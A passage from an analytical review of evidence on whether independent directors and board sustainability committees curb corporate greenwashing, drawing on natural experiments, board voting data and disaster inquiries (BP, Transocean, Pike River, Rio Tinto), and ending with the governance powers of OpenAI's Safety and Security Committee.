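Rodrigue and colleagues may have found no higher spending because their sample was too small to detect it. Their 219 observations would come from only about 37 companies if each appeared in all six years. The delay before emissions fall can't explain the result, because companies have to pay for new equipment before it reduces pollution. A much larger study of capital spending would better test whether committees have any influence, and would give an answer years before emissions data could.

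## Natural experiments and reforms that changed boards from outside

Suppose campaigners discover that a company has been dumping waste in a river. Its performance rating drops but its sustainability report stays just as positive, so its gap score rises. The directors respond by setting up a sustainability committee. If many companies do this, committees will be more common where gaps are large, even if every committee helps to reduce the gap.

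In an invented example, 20 of 100 companies come under attack and start with a gap score of 1, while the other 80 start at 0. Twelve of the attacked companies and eight of the others set up a committee, and each committee lowers its company's gap by 0.2. The average gap is then 0.4 at companies with a committee and 0.1 at companies without one. A researcher who simply compared the two groups would conclude that committees raise the gap by 0.3.

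This selection problem affects whole boards as well as committees. Wintoki (2008) examined over 6,000 companies between 1991 and 2003 and found that board structure depended on past performance. After allowing for this and for hidden differences between companies, the study found no causal relation between board structure and current performance. It wasn't about the environment, but the conflicting estimates for independent directors and greenwashing come from similar data.

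### What statistical adjustments can repair

Firm fixed effects, which compare each company with itself over time, remove permanent differences between companies but not the effect of an attack in a particular year. They can even reverse the direction of the error. If the gap is 1 in the year of the attack and drifts back to 0.4 as the scandal fades, a committee that began work in between will seem to have caused a fall that would have happened anyway.

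Matching can account for scandals if researchers record them, but not for a big investor's private warning or a cleanup plan known only to managers.

An instrumental variable is something that makes a company more likely to have a committee but has no other connection with the company's gap. Good ones are hard to find, and the one that Gull and colleagues used fails if investors are putting pressure on a whole industry. Readers have to judge the argument that no other connection exists, because the data can't fully test it.

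A law or stock-exchange rule that forces some companies to change their boards gets closer to an experiment. Researchers can then use a method called difference-in-differences:

*effect = change at companies that the rule affects − change at other companies*

The second term removes trends common to both groups, such as a general decline in pollution. The method assumes that, without the rule, the two groups would have changed by the same amount.

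### Compulsory independence in the United States

In 2003 the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq began to require companies to have a majority of independent directors on their boards and only independent directors on their audit, compensation and nominating committees. Many companies already met these standards, so the rules changed only some boards. Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang used this difference to study workplace safety between 1996 and 2008, and summarise the results in *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024).

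Injury and illness rates at companies that had to switch to an independent board fell by 9% of the sample average, relative to rates at other companies. The chance that a workplace broke federal safety standards also fell, by 17% of the average.

This is the best evidence so far that independent directors can change what a company does, because the outcomes don't come from a rating firm. American employers keep their own injury records, so some of the fall in injuries could be due to poorer record-keeping, but that wouldn't explain the fall in violations. Guo and Wang also found that the affected companies improved by spending more on safety relative to their assets and sales, and by tying the chief executive's pay to safety more often. These directors used their control over spending and pay, whereas Rodrigue and colleagues found no link between environmental committees and spending on cleaner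 equipment.

The result may not fully apply to the environment. Guo and Wang argue that managers spend less on safety than would be best for shareholders, and that independent directors correct this because their careers depend more on shareholders' approval. The improvement was greater where companies faced more media coverage and a higher risk of labour lawsuits, and it was concentrated at companies with more long-term, employee-friendly institutional investors. By the same logic, independent directors have more reason to prevent a chemical spill that would lead to a lawsuit than to cut carbon emissions that are legal. Guo and Wang also didn't examine what companies said about safety, so their study can't show whether those claims became more accurate.

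The 2003 rules changed several things at once. Guo and Wang found that the switch to a fully independent audit committee also had a large effect on safety, which makes it harder to attribute changes in safety to the independent board majority alone. The affected companies were also unusual. Kay and Vojtech (2015), in *Corporate governance responses to director rule changes*, point out that companies had been moving towards independent boards for years, so those affected by the rules had "chosen" not to have one. Difference-in-differences removes any permanent effect of that choice, but it doesn't remove differences in how the companies were already changing.

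Forcing out insiders can also be costly. Bowen and Taillard found higher overheads and lower labour productivity at companies that had to replace directors after the 2002 reforms. They attribute this to the loss of directors, particularly former employees, who understood how the company worked. This supports Harris and Raviv's view that insiders have knowledge outsiders lack. Greater caution might also explain some of the extra cost.

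### National board reforms

Other countries introduced board reforms at different times, which allows a much larger comparison. *Corporate Governance Reforms Around the World* used more than 20,000 yearly observations from 34 countries between 2002 and 2011. Companies' environmental and social scores rose after a reform, compared with those of companies in countries that had not yet reformed. The rise began in the second year and lasted. The researchers found no effect when they repeated the test with false reform dates, which makes it less likely that the rise was part of a steady upward trend.

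The rise was larger where institutional investors held more of the shares, where insiders held fewer, and in countries with stricter legal systems. Compulsory rules also had more effect than codes that let a company explain why it hasn't complied, presumably because companies choose to explain when the reform would matter most. The published version, *Board reforms around the world*, attributes the rise mainly to the compulsory rules.

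The researchers found no change in four reporting practices: publishing a separate sustainability report, following the Global Reporting Initiative's standards, paying for an outside check, and including sustainability in the financial report. If performance rose and disclosure stayed the same, the gap score would have fallen because companies did more. No other mandate study comes as close to testing the gap. But the four practices are crude measures of disclosure, since a company can make bolder claims in its reports without changing any of the four.

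The study used Asset4 scores but examined the environmental and social scores separately from governance. This is an advantage over studies that use a combined rating, because a company shouldn't have gained environmental points just for appointing independent directors. The environmental score still mixes measured results with policies and programmes. Haque and Ntim found that British companies with more independent directors had more carbon initiatives but no clear reduction in emissions. The reforms could have had the same effect.

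A government that rewrites its rules for boards may also tighten its environmental laws at about the same time, and the false dates wouldn't reveal that. The reforms also combined several changes. Fauver, Hung and colleagues (2015), in *Board Reforms and Firm Value*, studied reforms in 41 countries and list independent directors, audit committees and the separation of chair from chief executive as major components. The study of environmental scores found similar results for each type of reform, but where a country introduced all three together, it is impossible to tell which one mattered.

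### Majority voting and the first woman director

In *Renewable Governance*, later published in the *Journal of Accounting Research*, Dyck, Lins and colleagues (2018) asked whether directors would do more for the environment if they were new or could lose their seats more easily. They argue that investors often care more about environmental risks than boards do, and that boards won't act on investors' wishes until something renews their thinking. They studied two events that might have that effect at 3,293 companies in 41 countries.

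One event that changed boards from outside is the adoption of majority voting. Under the older system, plurality voting, an unopposed candidate could join the board with a single vote, because shareholders could only vote for a candidate or withhold their votes. Under majority voting, a candidate needs more than half of the votes cast, so shareholders can reject management's choice. The other is the arrival of the first woman director, which often follows pressure from governments or investors.

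*Renewable governance*, a summary from the Italian business school SDA Bocconi, reports that each event was associated with a 3–4% increase in environmental performance when the researchers compared each company with itself over time. In a 2020 draft of the study, the average environmental score was 54 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 31, so a 3–4% increase is about two points, or 0.06 standard deviations.

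The draft by Dyck and colleagues also shows how much the estimates depend on the comparison:

| Comparison in the 2020 draft | First woman director | Majority voting | One more item on an index of traditional governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between companies | +14.7% | +9.2% | +3.1% |
| Same company over time | +3.1% | +4.8% | +1.4% |
| French quota, boards that had no women | +12% to +16% | – | – |
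| Quotas in seven countries | +6% to +9% | – | – |
| Investor campaign in Canada | – | +21% to +40% | – |

Most of the difference between companies with and without a woman director disappears when each company is compared with itself over time, as we would expect if companies that were already greener were also more likely to appoint women. Estimates based on outside events are larger than these within-company estimates, so those studies' designs need a closer look.

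France passed a law in 2011 that required women to hold at least 20% of board seats by 2014 and 40% by 2016. Companies had to comply whatever their managers thought about the environment. Scores improved by 12–16% more at companies whose boards had no women in 2010 than at those whose boards already had at least one. The two groups' scores had been rising at similar rates before the law.

However, the French model measures percentage gains, which favours companies that start low. A rise of six points is 12% for a company that scores 50 but 7% for one that scores 85. French companies averaged 82 in 2012, so those that already had women on their boards may have had little room to improve. France also widened its environmental reporting rules for large companies in these years, which would have helped the scores of companies that had published least. The estimate for seven countries is smaller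 and probably more reliable, since it doesn't depend only on events in France.

In Canada, the outside pressure came from an investor group, the Canadian Coalition for Good Governance. In 2005 and 2006 it wrote to companies and telephoned them to ask for majority voting, but did not ask them to improve their environmental performance. Companies that adopted majority voting in 2006 or 2007 then improved their environmental performance more than companies that kept their existing voting rules.

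I find the Canadian result less convincing than the French one because companies could refuse investors' requests about voting. A board that agrees to them may also be more willing to listen to investors about pollution. The estimate is also imprecise. It is 21% on one environmental score and 40% on another built from the same database, with only 237 yearly observations.

Dyck and colleagues found "suggestive" evidence that renewal was more strongly associated with environmental performance in countries with better institutions and at companies with more motivated institutional investors. Companies' investors also seemed to matter in the results for American workplace safety and for national board reforms.

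The study shows little about board independence itself, because an independent majority is only one of six items in the draft's index of traditional governance, which also covers items such as a separate chair and equal voting rights for all shares. The index had almost no association with environmental performance in countries with weak institutions. Its association with environmental performance was also no longer statistically significant when the researchers counted only the environmental matters most important to each industry.

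Dyck and colleagues looked for an outside event that changed board independence between 2004 and 2015 but found no convincing one, because most national reforms came earlier. According to research they cite, women who joined boards under Norway's quota were less likely than men to be insiders. A quota may therefore also raise independence, and the French data can't separate the effect of directors being independent from the effect of their being new or female.

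### Directors who die or have to resign

Sudden deaths provide a natural experiment because nobody chooses when they remove a director. In *The Value of Independent Directors*, Nguyen-Dang and Nielsen (2008) studied 270 directors in the United States who died suddenly between 1994 and 2007. The share price fell by almost 1% on average when an independent director died, but did not react clearly to the death of an insider or a director with ties to the company. Investors evidently valued independent directors, though possibly as much for their contacts as for their scrutiny. The study did not measure environmental outcomes.

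The same design could test whether pollution rises after an independent director dies. It would need a large sample, because a single director on a board of about ten has little influence, and companies usually fill the seat before any change in emissions would appear.

In October 2013 China introduced Rule 18, which affected many companies at once by forcing politically connected independent directors to resign. Wang used the rule in *Political Connections, Environmental Violations and Punishment* to study the punishment of heavily polluting companies between 2012 and 2015. Punishment is hard to interpret as an outcome because a company that loses a director with government connections may face more penalties from losing that protection, even if it pollutes no more than before. These directors also counted as independent, which is another reason to doubt that the formal label describes a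 director's role.

### India's compulsory committees

India has come closest to an experiment with sustainability committees, since section 135 of its Companies Act 2013 makes many companies set one up. As Khanna (2025), in *The Political Economy of India's Corporate Social Responsibility Reforms*, explains, the section applies to a company that exceeds any one of three thresholds in a financial year:

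- sales of 10 billion rupees (about $125 million)
- net profits of 50 million rupees (about $625,000)
- net worth of 5 billion rupees (about $62.5 million)

Under the original law, such a company had to form a CSR committee of three directors, at least one of them independent. The committee recommends and monitors a CSR policy, which the board approves and publishes. The company also had to spend at least 2% of its average net profits over the previous three years on social causes or explain why it hadn't, an option it did not have for the committee.

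The government later made the spending compulsory too. Amendments in 2019 removed the option of explaining a shortfall, required companies to set unspent money aside, and introduced criminal liability. After businesses protested, amendments in 2021 replaced the criminal liability with larger civil penalties.

Dharmapala and Khanna (2016), in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, found that companies spending less than 2% before the law increased their CSR activity, while large companies that had been spending more than 2% cut back. Some movement towards the middle would happen without any law, because companies tend to spend less after an unusually generous year. But in the 2025 work, Khanna reports that those that had been spending more than 2% came down to 2%, which suggests that the legal minimum had become a target. Khanna also reports that companies raising their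 CSR spending reduced their advertising, as if the two were substitutes.

*Incentives for corporate social responsibility in India* compared companies near the thresholds and found that the law also made them more likely to report CSR spending. Companies subject to the law spent an average of 1% of profits, half the goal. Compliance later improved, and Khanna, citing the government's tracking website, says most companies now meet the 2% requirement.

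Little of this concerns greenwashing. Companies can direct CSR spending to schools, health or the arts as well as the environment, but spending in the normal course of business doesn't count. A factory can include the cost of planting trees in a nearby town, but probably not the cost of a filter for its own chimney. A company could therefore comply fully with section 135 and gain something attractive to publicise without reducing its pollution.

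The committee's effect is also almost impossible to separate from that of the spending rule, because the same thresholds trigger both, as Oxford Law Blogs explains. Any jump in spending at the threshold therefore combines the two effects. The committee does have a real task, according to *Beyond disclosure*, because the law lets it decide how and where to spend. But a company told to spend 2% of its profits would probably spend more even without a committee.

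The 2021 amendments may make it possible to separate the committee's effect from that of the spending rule. A company required to spend 5 million rupees or less, which corresponds to average profits of up to 250 million rupees, must still spend the money but can now leave the committee's work to the full board. Companies just above and just below this cut-off have nearly the same spending obligation, but only those above it must have a committee. Comparing the two groups would test whether the committee changes how a company spends the money, provided that enough companies below the cut-off have dissolved theirs.

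### No experiment yet on boards and the gap

No credible experiment has yet shown whether independent directors or a sustainability committee narrow the gap between a company's environmental claims and its environmental performance. Studies of changes imposed on boards from outside measure injuries, ratings or spending. Experiments that do measure greenwashing use changes to something other than boards. *Research on the Impact of Environmental Judicial Specialization on Corporate Greenwashing Behavior* (2026), for example, uses the gradual introduction of specialised environmental courts in China.

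In *Going green or greenwashing*, Peng, Anderson and colleagues used the spread of China's air-quality monitoring network to study listed companies between 2009 and 2020. Greenwashing increased in the short run, when monitoring and enforcement were still limited. Companies apparently felt pressure to look clean before they faced any serious risk of being caught. A new committee could create the same conditions inside a company if it asked for evidence of progress but could not check it.

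Timing partly explains the missing experiment. The American exchanges made board independence compulsory in 2003, when few companies published enough environmental information to calculate a gap score. Japan may be a better place to look, because its boards had few independent directors until 2015, when a national code called for at least two. By then, many large Japanese companies were publishing sustainability data. Companies could choose not to comply if they explained why, so a study would still have to account for that choice.

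## What directors do in practice: votes, interviews and inquiries

A director who thinks the company's environmental claims are inflated can question managers, ask for a new draft or vote against the proposal. Panel studies and natural experiments provide only indirect evidence of these actions, through results such as ratings and emissions. Voting records, interviews and official inquiries provide more direct evidence, although each covers only part of what happens in a boardroom.

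### Votes in Chinese boardrooms

Most boards keep individual directors' votes private, but researchers can see more of them in China. Using Chinese board voting data, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *The role of independent directors in mitigating corporate greenwashing* that independent directors were more likely to dissent when greenwashing was severe, and that greenwashing tended to decrease after they dissented.

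The first finding is some of the most direct evidence that independent directors act as monitors. In Ghitti and colleagues' view, a flattering report would give directors a green reputation, but at least some directors in China opposed management instead. However, directors also vote on loans, appointments and acquisitions, and a company that misleads people about pollution may have other problems. A dissenting vote at a heavy greenwasher could therefore be a reaction to something other than the greenwashing.

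The second finding is harder to interpret. Directors are most likely to dissent in the worst years, just as companies set up committees after a scandal, and the gap would probably have narrowed anyway. A fair test would compare these companies with others that had equally wide gaps but whose directors all voted yes. Even then, a regulator's investigation might embolden directors to dissent and also make managers more careful, so the narrowing could be wrongly attributed to the vote.

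Ma and colleagues also found that independent directors on boards with an entrenched hierarchy were less able to challenge misleading disclosures. This fits the American evidence on co-opted directors and unfulfilled share buybacks. In China the chair is usually more powerful than the chief executive, so directors who vote against a proposal are often opposing the chair.

Directors with an environmental background were even more likely to dissent. In these data, they seem to have used their knowledge to object rather than to make a report more flattering, which Qiu worried experts might do.

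Vote counts understate disagreement among directors. For certain transactions, Chinese independent directors must publish a written opinion as well as vote, so a director can approve a proposal and still show outsiders that she has doubts. *Consentient Votes With Reservation* (2026) examines how the tone of these opinions affects investors' reactions when the directors vote yes. Other directors persuade managers to change a proposal before the meeting, so their objections don't appear in the votes.

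An absence of dissent may therefore mean either that directors are compliant or that managers have learned not to bring them weak claims. In the earlier illustration of a manager considering an inflated claim, the well-informed, strict board would never need to dissent, because the manager would not make the claim.

### Directors with environmental expertise

Expertise might make directors not only more willing to object but also better at changing what a company does. Asad, Hennig and colleagues (2023), in *From attention to action*, tested this with 11,634 yearly observations of 1,517 non-financial companies in the United States, Canada and 13 European countries between 2003 and 2016. They expected expert directors to draw managers' attention to people other than shareholders, and to help managers act by supplying information and judging the risks of green investments.

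To measure expertise, the researchers searched directors' biographies for words such as "ecology", "renewable" and "pollution", and removed false matches such as "gynecology". Directors got one point each for environmental awards, environmental work outside business, relevant employment, and membership of a board committee on the environment, and a board's score was the sum of its directors' points. Boards had about eight members but scored only 0.79 on average, so a typical board had at most one director with one of these four credentials.

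They measured attention with 34 yes-or-no questions about how a company treats employees, customers, suppliers, communities and shareholders. They measured action with Asset4's environmental performance score. The table shows how each outcome in the following year differs with expertise.

| Outcome | Average | Difference for one more point of expertise | Standard error | Difference for one standard deviation more expertise |
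|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to stakeholders (0 to 1) | 0.32 | +0.006 | 0.002 | 0.05 standard deviations |
| Environmental performance (0 to 100) | 32.5 | +0.504 | 0.276 | 0.03 standard deviations |

Both differences are small. Even a director with all four kinds of experience would be associated with a performance score only two points higher, and that estimate could easily be due to chance. The evidence is firmer for attention than for action. Haque and Ntim similarly found more carbon initiatives without clearly lower emissions.

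The data also separate attention from action less clearly than the theory does. Many of the attention questions are about whether a company has a policy or monitors something. The performance score covers emissions, resource use and environmental innovation, but like other commercial ratings it depends partly on what companies disclose.

Counting a seat on the company's own environmental committee as expertise can also inflate the company's score. If each seat earns a point, a company that appoints three directors to a new committee gains three points, even if none of them knows anything about the subject. Some of the apparent effect of expertise may therefore come from having a committee, or from whatever led the company to create one.

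Asad and colleagues calculated how strong a missing factor would have to be to undo their results. For attention, it would need a correlation of only about 0.09 with both expertise and the outcome, after allowing for the other variables. They find this reassuring because company size is their only control variable with that much influence. But 0.09 is a weak correlation, and an investor campaign could plausibly lead a company both to recruit an environmental expert and to adopt new policies. The researchers themselves ask readers to be cautious about inferring causation.

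Expertise seems to matter more where environmental legislation is more likely. The study used green parties' share of parliamentary seats as a rough measure of pressure for such legislation. In a country with no green members of parliament, each extra point of expertise is associated with a performance score 0.5 points higher. The estimates imply a difference of about 1.8 points where greens hold 5% of seats. Green votes also reflect what customers and employees want, so legislation may not explain the larger difference.

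In the same models, a ten-percentage-point increase in the share of outside directors goes with an environmental score 0.4 points lower. This would fit the slightly wider environmental gap that Erol and Çankaya found in Europe, if more independent boards had slightly lower environmental ratings and disclosed no less. Neither difference is large, but both count against the idea that independence alone improves a company's environmental conduct.

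Asad and colleagues also review research that is more encouraging about experts. In a 2019 study, Homroy and Slechten found lower greenhouse gas emissions at companies whose independent directors had previous experience of environmental issues. Selection could explain this result, as it could the opposite one for Taiwanese committees, because companies that already care about the environment may both emit less and recruit experts.

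### Advisers more than monitors

In a 2022 survey by the accounting firm PwC, cited by Asad and colleagues, 94% of directors said that environmental expertise was important on a board. The biographies suggest that few boards had much of it, at least up to 2016. Saying that expertise matters is easier than recruiting an expert, who would take up one of about ten seats.

Interviews suggest that directors also see their job differently from how monitoring theory describes it. In a 2021 study by Boivie and colleagues, directors put more emphasis on advising on strategy than on monitoring top managers. The directors Rodrigue and colleagues interviewed spoke mostly of protecting the company's reputation.

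Directors who act as advisers can still do a lot to reduce pollution, for example by persuading the chief executive that a cleaner plant will pay for itself. Managers may also be more open with an adviser than with an inspector, as Adams and Ferreira's models suggest. But checking whether last year's claims were true is a different job, and a director who helped set an ambitious target may be reluctant to report that the company has missed it.

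### BP's safety committee before Deepwater Horizon

Inquiries into disasters give a closer view of what a committee knew. BP had an explosion at its Texas City refinery in March 2005. On 20 April 2010, its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out, killing 11 people on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and causing a vast oil spill. By then BP's board had a Safety, Ethics and Environment Assurance Committee. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents, discusses the committee's work in detail in *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016).

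Much of the agency's criticism depends on the difference between personal safety and process safety. Personal safety concerns injuries to individuals from accidents such as slips and falls, while process safety concerns fires, explosions and leaks, which are rare but can kill many people at once. A company can do well at one and badly at the other. Around the time of the blowout, executives were touring the Deepwater Horizon, partly to celebrate its excellent injury record.

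After Texas City, an independent panel found a "substantial gulf" between how well BP's process safety systems worked and how well the company thought they did. In 2007 the Chemical Safety Board recommended that BP appoint a non-executive director with professional experience of refineries and process safety, and put that person on the board committee. By April 2010 BP had not done so, and none of the committee's independent members had a background in offshore drilling. BP had instead hired an outside expert to advise the board for five years, set up an executive committee on operational risk, expanded the board committee's role and created a quarterly safety report known as the Orange Book.

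The committee therefore received regular information, but much of it was of the wrong kind. The Orange Book covered exploration and production worldwide and included measures that BP also used in a report for its Gulf of Mexico managers. The Gulf report for 2009 contained these figures:

| Measure | Figure for 2009 |
|---|---|
| Deaths | 0 |
| Frequency of recordable injuries | 0.9 for BP staff, 0.54 for contractors |
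| Incidents that could have been very serious | 11, of which one concerned process safety |
| Leaks of oil, gas or other contained material | 26 for BP, 2 for contractors |
| Overdue inspections and tests of equipment | No figures |
| Assessments of major accident risk completed | No figures |
| Actions completed after those assessments | No figures |

The missing figures were the ones most likely to give warning of an accident. The report also left out well kicks, in which oil, gas or water from the surrounding rock pushes into a well and can cause a blowout if the crew fails to control it. The Orange Book set no targets either, so a director could see a number without knowing whether it was good enough.

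The Chemical Safety Board argues that committee members without experience of drilling or process safety could rely entirely on BP's employees to point out what was missing. A former drilling engineer on the committee might have asked how often wells had kicked and how quickly crews had responded. But the agency says only that it is fair to ask whether such a director would have made a difference. One reason for doubt is that BP created the Orange Book after hiring the outside expert, and the gaps remained.

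The committee was poorly placed to stop the accident because it received data only every three months, while the crew made its critical decisions within hours. The committee had to exert its influence earlier, through the goals BP set for managers and the way BP paid them. A former vice president of drilling described "incredible pressure" to cut costs in 2008 and 2009. The vice president in charge at the time of the accident had personal goals for containing costs but none for process safety.

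BP's new chief executive, Bob Dudley, ordered a review to bring pay into line with the company's safety goals only after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Guo and Wang's study of American workplaces suggests that directors can do the most good by aligning pay with such goals.

BP's public statements had the same weakness as the committee's data. In the 2009 annual report, the chief executive, Tony Hayward, reported a 20% improvement in the injury rate and a 90% reduction in major incidents in the refining business since 2005. The report did not give the number of major incidents, so readers could not tell whether the reduced number was low. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that BP had met its legal disclosure duties, but BP's disclosure was selective, which counts as greenwashing under some definitions.

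### Committees that seldom met

Transocean, the contractor that operated the rig, also had a board committee for health, safety and the environment. According to the Chemical Safety Board, that committee met once in 2010, the year of the disaster, while the audit committee met 17 times. A different committee, responsible for executive pay, set the bonus formula. In 2009, financial results counted for 70% of a bonus, safety for 20% and the building of new rigs for 10%. The safety component measured personal injuries and dropped objects, but not process safety.

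On those measures, 2010 was Transocean's best year ever for safety. The company said so when it disclosed its executives' bonuses, and its chief executive had to apologise after a public outcry. An active safety committee might have objected to the claim or, more usefully, to the company formula that made it accurate. By 2014 Transocean had raised the weight of safety to 30% and started to count process safety events.

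The safety committee at Pike River Coal in New Zealand had not met for 13 months when an underground explosion destroyed the company's only mine in November 2010. Its charter required a meeting at least every six months. The committee had two members, and its duties did not specifically include major hazards. None of the company's directors had experience of underground coal mining.

An insurance survey had identified the risk of a methane explosion at Pike River, but the board did not know its results. Managers had assured the directors that methane was more of a nuisance than a serious problem. Pike River needed directors who would ask to see what insurers and safety consultants had found, not better detection of a hazard the survey had already documented.

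Most of the panel studies would record Transocean and Pike River the same as a company whose committee met every month. Counting meetings, as Meqbel and colleagues did, would have singled out both committees but would not have revealed the problem at BP.

### Rio Tinto and Juukan Gorge

On 24 May 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto blasted an area of Juukan Gorge in Western Australia to extend an iron ore mine. The blast devastated two rock shelters sacred to the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people, the traditional owners of the land. People used the site as long as 46,000 years ago. SBS's *Rio's heritage revamp after Juukan saga* puts the ore's value at $188 million.

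This is a case of decoupling, though not of greenwashing in the strict sense, since the damage was to cultural heritage. Rio Tinto's *Board review of cultural heritage management* (2020) concluded that the company had legal permission for the blast but had failed to meet its own standards, which went further than the law.

A board committee was also responsible for heritage. Thompson (2020), *Governance engagement*, is the text of a briefing that Rio Tinto's chairman, Simon Thompson, and two other directors gave to Australian investors. In it, the chair of the Sustainability Committee lists the committee's main responsibilities, which include relations with traditional owners, human rights, workplace safety, waste dams, water, climate change and the security of staff and property. The committee had to divide its attention between heritage and several other subjects that can also end in disaster.

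The committee could hardly have learned about Juukan Gorge from the company's list of risks, because the risk wasn't on it. Thompson calls it a "sleeping risk". Managers had decided almost eight years earlier to destroy the shelters and had obtained the necessary consents. The matter seemed settled, so the company stopped tracking it. Archaeologists reported in 2014 and 2018 that the site was of national significance, but the company did not reopen the decision. According to Board Agenda's *Australian parliamentary report slams Rio Tinto board and culture* (2020), the information seems to have gone no higher than the mine's general manager.

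A director can ask good questions about every item on a risk register and still miss risks that aren't on it. It would have been better to ask which important sites the company had permission to destroy in the next two years. Rio Tinto did ask this after the blast, and by December 2020 it had reviewed more than 1,000 heritage sites, starting with those its work might affect soonest, and had moved doubtful ones from "cleared for mining" back to "protected". The company collected this information in only a few months, so a determined committee could probably have had it before the blast.

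The reforms gave the Sustainability Committee new sources of information. Internal auditors would report to it directly on heritage, and it would receive an update at each of its six meetings in 2021. Its chair promised to visit the mines to check progress. A planned advisory group of Indigenous Australians would give traditional owners another way to raise complaints without going through local managers. These channels serve the same purpose for heritage as the audit committee Fama and Jensen describe serves for accounts.

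The reforms did less to give the committee power to stop a site from being disturbed. The head of the iron ore business would decide whether to disturb sites of low or moderate risk. The group chief executive would decide the more serious cases and take them to the board if necessary. The committee would oversee the system, but its consent would not be needed to disturb any site. Someone would still have to recognise that a case was serious enough for the board, which did not happen at Juukan Gorge.

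Investigators disagreed about how much to blame the directors. The board's own review found no single root cause and described a long series of decisions and omissions. Directors investigating their own company have an obvious reason to spread the blame, but the details Thompson later gave investors fit the review's account.

A parliamentary inquiry by the Joint Standing Committee on Northern Australia was more critical of the company's structure. Its interim report, *Never Again* (2020), blamed an arrangement that sidelined heritage protection and left staff with no clear way to raise concerns with executives in London. In separate comments that did not represent the whole committee's views, Senator Dean Smith argued that directors had enabled a culture in which lower-level managers felt unable to tell executives how important the shelters were. Pressenza's *How could they not have known?*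 objects that none of the report's eight recommendations to Rio Tinto deals with why its leaders didn't know.

The executives' punishment shows how much directors' strictness can depend on shareholders. In August 2020 the board withheld that year's bonuses from the chief executive and two other executives, and cut the chief executive's separate share award by £1 million. Thompson then spoke to about 70 shareholders in two weeks, as well as to governments and Indigenous leaders, and the board then agreed that all three executives would leave. ACCR, an Australian corporate responsibility campaign group, credits shareholders for the departures and calls the first penalties token. Institutional investors also mattered in several of the panel studies and natural experiments, and in this case their influence was visible within weeks.

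### Failures get inquiries and successes do not

Commissions investigate only the disasters that happen, such as a well blowout, so their cases can make committees look useless even if committees prevent many disasters. Suppose 90 of 100 hazardous companies have a safety committee, and that over ten years a company has a 2% chance of a disaster with a committee and a 4% chance without one. We would expect 1.8 disasters at companies with a committee and 0.4 at companies without. More than four-fifths of the expected disasters would be at companies with a committee, even though a committee halves the risk in this invented example.

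The same difficulty affects explanations of what went wrong. BP's committee lacked a drilling expert, but an investigator would have to know how many oil companies with good records also lacked one before blaming the disaster on this. The Conversation's *Juukan Gorge inquiry puts Rio Tinto on notice* reports that the parliamentary inquiry concluded the problems "are not unique" to Rio Tinto. If other miners had similar weaknesses and no such disaster, those weaknesses can only be part of the explanation.

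Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. An investigator who knows which shelters were destroyed will soon find the archaeologists' 2014 report, but a director in 2014 would have had to pick it out from the records of more than 1,000 sites without knowing which one would matter.

Cases are more useful for showing how information gets lost. Inquiries can establish that BP's figures left out well kicks and that Rio Tinto stopped tracking a risk once it had the consents, without comparing either company with others. They can't show how often such failures happen or whether a better committee would usually catch them.

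Researchers would need committee papers from ordinary years at ordinary companies to find cases where directors stopped a misleading claim before publication. Successive drafts of a sustainability report would be especially useful because they would show which claims were removed after directors read them. Companies have little reason to release such papers. Courts sometimes make internal documents public, as in the litigation over the Macondo well, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

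## Board safety bodies at frontier AI developers: their powers and record

Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee at OpenAI, testified at a trial in 2026 about when the committee had held management back. Most research on boards lacks a sworn account of this kind from a committee chair. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a frontier AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Its committee can stop the release of a model. Rio Tinto's Sustainability Committee had no comparable power, even after the reforms, to keep a mine from disturbing a heritage site.

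Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies on an outside trust that chooses most of its directors. Both companies present these bodies as safeguards, but outsiders can see only part of what either body does.

### How OpenAI's committee began

OpenAI started as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit's board later controlled a for-profit business. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure until Altman returned four days later, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but it couldn't run the company without the staff, and nearly all of the roughly 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Gioino (2026) in *Harvard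 Law*.

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, soon after the company began training its next major model. The members were four directors, including Altman, and five senior employees, among them the chief scientist and the heads of security and alignment (OpenAI, 2024). Six of the nine members worked for the company they were reviewing. The committee had 90 days to examine OpenAI's safeguards and could only make recommendations to the full board.

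Altman was no longer a member when the committee became independent that September. Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the committee would oversee releases with the full board and could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The company's leaders would brief the committee on the safety tests of each major model.

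In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The committee is part of the Foundation's board, so its members owe their duty to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

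| | May 2024 | September 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | Bret Taylor, who also chairs the board | Zico Kolter | Zico Kolter |
| Chief executive a member? | Yes | No | No |
| Main power | Recommends safeguards to the full board | Can delay a release | Can require safety measures, including halting a release |
| Duty of members | To the nonprofit | To the nonprofit | To the nonprofit, which is now separate from the company |

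### What the committee can stop

The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions from OpenAI before allowing its restructuring. Lawyers at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, checked OpenAI's compliance in a report for the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026). They are not neutral, since they regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public, but they reviewed each concession and gave OpenAI credit for several.

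Under these concessions, the committee has a contractual right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can also require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release. When the company's own directors decide such matters, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This rule is unusual, because a director of an ordinary company can always argue that a profitable risk is good for shareholders.

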